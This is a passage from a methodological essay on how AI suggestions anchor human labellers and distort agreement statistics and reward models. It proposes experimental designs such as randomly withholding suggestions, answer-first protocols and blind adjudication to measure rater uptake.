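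Two other ways of steering people gave less consistent results. Training participants to judge by either partial return or regret changed their choices, but only the regret training improved the learned reward functions. When participants moved to a different game after training, only the partial return training still had a significant effect. Changing the wording of the question worked for only some combinations of game and target.

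Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set out to make people's choices fit the learning algorithm's assumptions, and they succeeded. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about the quality of preference data. If an interface leads people to choose as the algorithm assumes, the algorithm will predict their choices well, whether or not those choices reflect what they want.

No published experiment seems to compare a reward model trained on raters' unaided choices between chatbot answers with one trained on choices made after raters saw which answer a model preferred. The claim that anchoring distorts chatbots' reward models is therefore an inference from evidence that raters follow suggestions in other labelling tasks, from the smaller experiments above, and from the fact that reward models fit whatever labels they receive.

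### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models, using 160,800 training comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels and trained two kinds of model, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion. The 8,552 test comparisons kept their original labels.

Wu measured the reward model's pairwise accuracy and score margin on the test set. Pairwise accuracy is how often the model scores the answer people chose higher than the rejected one. The score margin is the average amount by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one. According to curves fitted to the results, reversing 16.3% of the labels halves the margin for DeBERTa, and reversing 32.6% halves it for Gemma. Accuracy changed little at first. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed,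 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley–Terry model explains why. If a fraction s of labels flips at random, a share p becomes:

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

With 30% of labels flipped, a 60% majority becomes 54% and the score gap falls from 0.41 to 0.16. The majority's answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, so accuracy falls little even though the margin shrinks.

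Accuracy also did not show how much individual predictions changed. With only 10% of training labels flipped, DeBERTa's ranking of the two answers differed on about 11% of test pairs from its ranking after training on the original labels. Its accuracy hardly changed because many of those reversals made the ranking match the test label.

Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score margins or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the close pairs nearly eliminated the signal in both models, while flipping the clear ones left it largely intact. DeBERTa reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs when the close pairs were flipped and on 23% when the clear ones were. Suggestions would probably also have the most influence on close pairs, where people's own choices are least stable. But Wu reversed every label in the selected group, a more extreme change than suggestions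 would cause at a moderate uptake rate.

Wu also ran a best-of-N test, which approximates how a reward model improves a chatbot:

1. A language model writes 64 answers to each of 200 requests.
2. A reward model trained on partly flipped labels picks the answer it scores highest from the first N, with N rising from 1 to 64.
3. A reward model trained on the original labels scores the picks.

With the original labels, picking the reward model's top-rated answer raised the final score by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu flipped more labels, and at 50% the picks were no better than random. Yet every flawed reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidate answers grew, so developers who looked only at those scores would have seen steady progress. The final scores came from a reward model rather than people, and Wu did not retrain a chatbot.

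These experiments show that training reward models on bad labels does not obviously lower their accuracy, but random flips do not imitate anchoring well. Random flips pull every share towards 50% and shrink the margins. A suggestion that favours the majority's answer enlarges the margin, and one that favours the minority's answer can reverse it. A large margin would therefore be evidence against random errors but not against shared anchoring. Wu found that statistical tests could detect flipping even when only 10% of labels were flipped, but these tests need several trained models or a reference known to be clean. To detect anchoring, the reference would need choices that raters made without seeing suggestions.

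### When raters need the help

Choices made after seeing a suggestion are sometimes a better training target than unaided ones. Suppose answer A is fluent but contains a factual error, B is correct, and only 30% of raters working alone notice the error and choose B. A reward model trained on their choices scores B 0.85 points below A. If raters first see a correct suggestion favouring B, and half adopt it and the rest choose as before, the share choosing B rises to 65% and the model scores B 0.62 points above A. The reward model now prefers the correct answer, even though the rate at which two raters agree has fallen slightly, from 58% to 54.5%.

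Liu and colleagues found evidence that this kind of help can improve reward models. They had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs, each with a different amount of help, and trained a reward model on each set. The table gives the models' average scores on public tests.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
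| Also model-written criteria for judging the pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before this comparison, reward models trained on the three sets had scored within 0.6 points of each other, so differences between the sets are unlikely to explain the result. The annotators had not labelled the public tests, and some of the tests have checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematical problems. The gain is therefore much better evidence than higher annotator agreement would have been.

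The annotators also seem unlikely to have merely copied the models, because curation by language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points in a related comparison. But the models in the two comparisons may have had different tools, so this result doesn't establish how much the annotators relied on them.

For factual and technical pairs, the project often had a language model mark each answer as correct or incorrect before an annotator worked on the pair. The annotator still read the answers and remained responsible for the final choice, and the researchers call the process "human annotation", but the model's verdicts were effectively suggestions. The experiment tested the whole protocol at once, so it can't show whether the verdicts, the searches or the stricter rules produced the gain. Showing annotators evidence without a verdict might have provided much of the benefit with less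 over-reliance, as it did for Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers.

In another comparison from the project, the researchers relabelled their gold standard in several ways and counted matches. On objective pairs, people without language models matched it 81% of the time, and people and models together matched it 87% of the time. On subjective pairs, where there is often no error for a model to catch, the rates were 76% and 77%. The comparison is partly circular because the original annotators could use language models too. The gold standard may therefore contain some of those models' mistakes, which assisted labels would be more likely to repeat.

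## Study designs that separate consensus from shared anchoring

In the uptake model, agreement among assisted raters depends on three unknown rates: how often unassisted raters agree with each other (a), how often an unassisted rater matches the suggestion (m) and how often raters adopt it (u). Researchers who plan before labelling starts can estimate these rates using the five designs below. The worked numbers come from the standard example, in which raters working alone are right 80% of the time, the suggestion is right 70% of the time and u is 0.6.

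### Withholding suggestions at random

1. The model labels every item, and the researchers save its labels.
2. For each item, a computer picks at random which raters see the model's label. Alternatively, it assigns each person to an assisted or an unassisted group for the whole task.
3. The researchers compare agreement with and without suggestions. They also count how often each set of labels matches the saved suggestions, including those that the raters never saw.

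In the example, unassisted raters agree on 0.68 of items and assisted raters on 0.77. Unassisted labels match the hidden suggestion at m = 0.62, and assisted labels match the visible one at a rate M of about 0.85. Because M = u + (1−u)m, the uptake rate is:

u = (M − m) / (1 − m) = (0.848 − 0.62) / 0.38 = 0.6

Schroeder and colleagues used this design, with separate groups for each condition.

The design also produces mixed pairs, in which only one rater saw the suggestion, like those in Schulz and colleagues' study. In the example, mixed pairs agree on 64% of items, less than unassisted pairs do, so the suggestion has pulled assisted raters away from unassisted ones. If the suggestion were right 90% of the time, mixed pairs would agree on 72% of items, more than unassisted pairs. Higher agreement in mixed pairs than in unassisted pairs suggests that labels improved but doesn't prove it,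 since the model and the raters may share mistakes.

The most demanding part of these designs is collecting labels from people who haven't seen the model's suggestions. Agreement is also a noisy measure, so a study needs about 420 items, each labeled by one assisted and one unassisted pair of raters, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing agreement of 0.77 from 0.68 at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing match rates takes far fewer items.

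A rater who sees suggestions on half of the items may learn the model's labelling patterns and apply them to the rest, as the medical experts in Schulz and colleagues' study seem to have done. This carry-over shifts the unassisted labels towards the model's, so the estimate of u comes out too low. Using separate groups of raters for the assisted and unassisted items avoids this but requires more people, and groups of two or three can differ by chance. Suggestions also have to be withheld at random. If the software hides them whenever the model is unsure, the unassisted items are the hard ones, and the comparison can't separate the effect of assistance from that of difficulty.

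### Different suggestions for different raters

1. Two or more models label every item.
2. For each item, a computer decides at random which model's label each rater sees.
3. The researchers compare pairs of raters who saw the same model's label with pairs who saw labels from different models.

When raters see suggestions from different models, every rater still gets help, so the design takes little extra work beyond running a second model. Berzak and colleagues used different parsers this way to measure parser-specific bias.

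In the example, suppose both models are right 70% of the time and make independent errors. Two raters who both adopt their suggestions then agree only when the suggestions match, which happens on 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 of items. Overall agreement is 0.36 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.62 + 0.16 × 0.68 = 0.62, compared with 0.77 when both raters see the same suggestion. Rater accuracy is 74% in both conditions, so the difference of 0.15 comes from sharing alone.

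Comparison with an unassisted group would have shown agreement rising by only 0.09, from 0.68 to 0.77. This is the net result of two effects: poor suggestions make labels less accurate, which lowers agreement by 0.06, and seeing the same suggestions raises it by 0.15. Running both designs therefore shows more than running either alone. The opening section described three situations that all produce an agreement of 0.77, and the next table shows how the two extra measurements distinguish them.

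| Situation | Unassisted | Different suggestions | Shared suggestion | Single assisted label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions right 70% of the time, u = 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 74% |
| Suggestions right 90% of the time, u = 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 84% |
| Raters right about 86% of the time, u = 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 86% |

The gap between the last two agreement columns is u²(1 − c), where c is how often the two models' labels match. Researchers should calculate c before hiring raters, because models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right on 91 to 93% of pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from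 the same company. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found similar overlap when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

If the two models in the example had an error correlation of 0.56, raters shown suggestions from different models would agree on 0.70 of items, slightly more than unassisted raters do, although accuracy would still be only 74%. The gap would shrink from 0.15 to 0.07. Dividing the gap by 1 − c corrects the estimate of u, but it can't reveal mistakes that both models suggested.

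Pairing a leading model with a small open one would help separate consensus from shared anchoring, because the errors of such pairs had a correlation of only 0.07 in Hossain and colleagues' tests. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so some raters would get worse suggestions and might learn to ignore them.

### Random and planted suggestions

1. For some items, a computer picks the suggested label at random.
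2. Raters label these items along with the rest, without knowing which they are.
3. The researchers compare how often raters give a label when the computer suggested it and when it did not.
4. They relabel the items before adding them to the dataset.

A study can measure anchoring by randomly assigning which label is suggested for each item. With two categories, X and Y, let p be the share of items that raters would label X unaided, and let u be the share of the time that they adopt the suggestion regardless of the item. If they otherwise judge as they would unaided, they choose X at a rate of u + (1−u)p when X is suggested and (1−u)p when Y is suggested. The difference between the two rates is u. Estimating it doesn't require an answer key, because random assignment makes p the same on average for both groups of items.

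Suppose raters choose X on 80% of 400 ratings where the computer suggested X, and on 20% of 400 where it suggested Y. Then u is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. If the ratings are independent, its standard error is the square root of (0.8 × 0.2 / 400 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or about 0.03, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.54 to 0.66. The same data give p = 0.20 / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50.

Experiments on what changes people's reliance on suggestions need many more participants, because each person experiences only one condition. Beck and colleagues randomised whether the early suggestions were right or wrong, and calculated that they needed at least 2,750 people.

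In a variant for items with known answers, researchers plant wrong suggestions and count how often raters keep them. In the two-category example, raters keep 68% of the planted errors. But they would give the same wrong label to 20% of these items without suggestions, so over-reliance accounts for only 48 of those 68 percentage points.

Random suggestions are less accurate than real ones. With two categories, they are right only half the time. A rater who notices may stop trusting them, and the study would then underestimate u for normal work. The size of this bias is hard to predict, because visible errors seem to have made translators more careful but not Eckman's listers. Researchers can limit the problem by randomising the suggestions for only a small share of the items.

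A better option is to randomise between the labels of two real models on the items where they differ. Both suggestions are then plausible, and the same subtraction gives u. The estimate applies only to those items, which are probably harder than average and may have higher uptake.

### Recording an answer before showing the suggestion

1. The rater labels the item alone, and the software saves the answer.
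2. The software reveals the suggestion.
3. The rater keeps or revises the answer, and the software saves the final version too.

If raters label every item before seeing the model's suggestion and then give a final answer, researchers can calculate kappa for both the first and final answers. In the uptake model, u is the share of first answers differing from the suggestion that raters then change to match it.

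In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the procedure with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-ray images of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave a percentage for each finding and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw the output only after they had answered.

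| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between radiologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. Their kappa of 0.49 is therefore close to what it would have been without the AI. If the other group would have matched the AI as often as this group did without help, its uptake was roughly 0.2, but the groups are so small that this estimate is very uncertain.

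The low revision rate is also the design's main weakness. People tend to stick with an answer once they have given it, so asking for an answer first changes the behaviour that the researcher wants to measure, and 5% can't serve as an estimate of uptake in projects that show the suggestion from the start. The row for cases where the AI was right shows that the design also gives up some of the benefit of a good suggestion. Raters who know that help is coming might also put less effort into the first answer.

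Having raters answer before they see the model's suggestion may add little time. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the groups with and without this step both averaged about 190 seconds per image. The evidence on whether the step reduces reliance is mixed. Among the earlier experiments with lay participants that they review, one found that answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice, while another detected no anchoring.

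Their data also allow an estimate of the flag's effect that needs no false suggestions. The AI flagged findings it rated just above 60% but not those just below, although the X-ray evidence for the two should be similar. Radiologists who saw the AI at once marked 20% of findings rated 55 to 59% and 48% of those rated 60 to 65%, a difference of 28 points. Among those who answered before seeing the AI, the difference was 15 points, and few of these can be due to the flag because they changed so few answers afterward. The flag therefore accounts for about 13 points. Any project whose software displays a suggestion above a cut-off can make a similar comparison, but the result applies only near the cut-off. Here it also leaves out the influence of the percentage, which radiologists saw with or without a flag.

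*SciPaths* (2026) combined this procedure with different suggestions for different raters. Annotators broke down a scientific contribution into the earlier contributions it depended on. In a pilot, two worked without a language model, while the others read the paper and drafted their own breakdown before consulting different models. Average agreement between pairs ranged from 69.3% to 78.1%, which the researchers judged similar enough to allow optional assistance. Drafting first and using different models both make shared anchoring less likely. But the pilot had few annotators, and comparing drafts with final versions would have tested the models' influence more directly than measuring agreement between people.

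### Blind adjudication

1. The researchers collect an assisted and an unassisted label for each item, from different people.
2. They pick out the items on which the two labels differ.
3. A new judge sees both labels in random order, without knowing their sources, and chooses the better one or marks both as acceptable.

This design measures whether the model's influence on raters improved the labels, whereas the other designs measure only the influence. It takes less work than having experts relabel everything, because judges see only the disputed items, which are about 36% of the total in the standard example.

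On those items, the unassisted label is right 58% of the time. With perfect judges, a study would need about 275 disputed items to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. If the judges are right only 80% of the time, they prefer the unassisted label on just 55% of disputed items, and the study needs about 770 items. An even split among fallible judges is therefore weak evidence that suggestions did no harm, so better judges are worth paying for.

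Matching labels can both be wrong, and the judges never see those items. In the example, both labels are wrong on 5.2% of items. A researcher who treats all matching labels as correct will overestimate the accuracy of assisted and unassisted labels by 5.2 points each, though the difference between them will still be right. To estimate the true accuracy, the researcher should also have judges label a random sample of the matching items without seeing the existing labels. Judges who have worked with the model's output could prefer its labels out of habit, so the researcher should choose judges who have not.

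### Why statistics can't replace these designs

Statisticians have long studied raters with related errors, but their methods do not remove shared anchoring from data already collected. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024), in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, simulated pairs of raters who are sometimes uncertain and whose decisions can be correlated. They compared nine coefficients, including kappa and alpha, with a benchmark for "true" agreement. The benchmark counts agreement from correlated decisions as true because the researchers attribute the correlation to the same material and similar training. This makes sense for their purpose, but correlation caused by a shared suggestion would also count as true agreement, so even a coefficient that matched the benchmark perfectly would not correct for shared anchoring.

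Latent class models, which medical researchers use to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests without a gold standard, have a related problem. They treat the patient's true condition as unknown and infer each test's accuracy from how the results overlap. The basic version assumes that the tests' errors are independent once the true condition is fixed. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* notes that ignoring any remaining correlations can bias the estimates, and *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* explains that generally positive correlations make tests look more accurate than they are.

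This bias can be large. In the standard example, three assisted raters agree on 77% of items, and the basic model would estimate that each is right 86% of the time, when the true figure is 74%. With only three raters, the model would also fit the data perfectly, so the analyst would see no sign of the error. More elaborate models allow for correlated errors, but *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* advises that analysts should ideally specify in advance which tests are related, and a shared suggestion makes every pair of raters related.

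If the researchers do have an answer key, they can calculate how many independent raters a panel is worth. With n raters and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the effective number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example, five raters who share the suggestion have an error correlation of 0.39, so they measure an average error rate as precisely as 1.9 independent raters would. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number does not predict how often the panel's majority vote is right. Hard items also produce correlated errors, so the number is most useful when compared with the same calculation for unassisted raters.

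Correlated labels also make ordinary significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. In one of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, with samples of 100 items, a test that treated every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that treated each item as one observation found it in 52%.

### Telling legitimate disagreement from error

Unassisted ratings show how much people disagree, but not whether the disagreement reflects mistakes or different reasonable readings. Having raters label the same items again can partly answer this. If they disagree with their own earlier answers as often as with each other, there are probably no stable differences between them.

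Suppose each rater has a settled answer for every item but sometimes records the other one by accident. Let S be how often a rater's two attempts match and A how often two raters match. With two categories and independent slips, the rate at which their settled answers match is:

(A + S − 1) / (2S − 1)

If two raters agree with each other on 68% of items (A = 0.68) and each repeats their own answer on 68% of items at a second attempt (S = 0.68), slips explain all the disagreement. If S is 0.82 instead, their settled answers match on only 78% of items, so they really differ on the other 22%. *Bayesian Joint Modeling of Interrater and Intrarater Reliability with Multilevel Data* (2024) offers a fuller method for yes-or-no ratings, which estimates both kinds of consistency together. Raters should make both attempts unassisted, with enough time between them to forget their first answers.

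A stable difference between raters can still be a mistake, such as one rater consistently misreading a rule, so it also helps to compare groups of raters. In the earlier example of a quote in which 60% of readers see mistrust of a vaccine, two randomly chosen readers agree 52% of the time. That would be true if every reader had the same 60% chance of seeing mistrust, and also if 90% of one group and 30% of another, equally large group saw it. In the second case, readers agree 70% of the time within groups and only 34% of the time across them. If the same gap appears with new readers and similar quotes, it is unlikely to be noise.

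Assisted labels understate such gaps. If everyone sees the tag suggested and u is 0.6, the two groups' shares become 96% and 72%, and the difference shrinks from 60 points to 24. In general, a common suggestion multiplies the difference by 1 − u. Omar and colleagues recommend running their test separately within groups when perspectives matter. Researchers who do this therefore need unassisted labels from each group.

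Researchers can test whether unclear instructions cause disagreement by changing the instructions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) describes a procedure in which experts rate a batch independently, measure agreement, discuss their differences and write new decision rules before the next batch. If agreement rises on fresh items, also rated independently, unclear rules probably caused much of the earlier disagreement. If informed raters understand each other's reasons and still choose differently, the project should keep both answers.

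### What to report beside kappa

Recent guidance covers some of what readers need. The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues, last revised in June 2026, require authors to report model versions and settings. For subjective judgements, they recommend that people and models judge the same material independently, and that authors report agreement for each round. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which studies how model-made labels can lead researchers to false conclusions, recommends that researchers list every model and prompt they tried and release human and model labels together. It also warns against treating high agreement among people as a sign that a task is safe to automate.

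This guidance applies most directly to models that label on their own, and assisted labelling needs further guidance. Baltes and colleagues repeat Krippendorff's advice to require an alpha of at least 0.8 for reliable data. In the standard example, raters could reach 0.8 by adopting the suggestion 86% of the time, but only 71% of their labels would be right.

A paper that reports kappa for assisted labels should therefore also report:

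- which model and prompt produced the suggestions, and whether all raters of an item saw the same one
- whether raters saw the suggestion before or after giving an answer of their own
- kappa or alpha for unassisted ratings of a random sample of the same material
- how often assisted and unassisted labels matched the suggestions, and the uptake rate that follows
- any test with planted errors, including how often unassisted raters made the same errors
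- confidence intervals calculated by resampling whole items, not single labels
- a data file with the rater, suggestion, first answer (if any) and final answer for every label

### A cheap design for a small project

A project with four raters can obtain most of these figures from 100 items:

1. Before the main work begins, draw 100 items at random and save the model's label for each.
2. Have all four raters label every item separately. For each item, let a computer choose two of them to see the suggestion.
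3. Calculate alpha for the unassisted labels, which is possible even though the two unassisted raters change from item to item.
4. Estimate u from the two match rates.
5. Pick one assisted and one unassisted label at random for each item, and ask a fifth person to judge blindly wherever they differ.

If the project already planned to collect two assisted labels per item, the extra work is 200 unassisted labels. At a minute each, that takes a little over three hours, plus the time for judging.

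In the standard example, the estimate of u would be 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.07, which is clear evidence of heavy reliance. The comparison of agreement would be much less conclusive, because the difference of 0.09 has a standard error of about 0.06. About 36 items would be in dispute, and the judge would have to favour the same side on at least 25 of them to show with statistical significance which labels are better. Four raters are too few to show how much uptake varies between them.

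A project with only two raters can still estimate u if the computer picks one of them to see the suggestion on each item. The standard error rises to about 0.10, and the project can't calculate an unassisted kappa because one rater in every pair has seen the suggestion.

If uptake (u) is 0.2 or less, the project can probably show suggestions for the rest of the work without distorting agreement much, since uptake of 0.2 changes agreement by less than 0.01 in the example. If u is much higher, the researchers should report the unassisted alpha as their measure of reliability and keep withholding suggestions on a random few per cent of items, in case reliance grows as the raters get used to the model.
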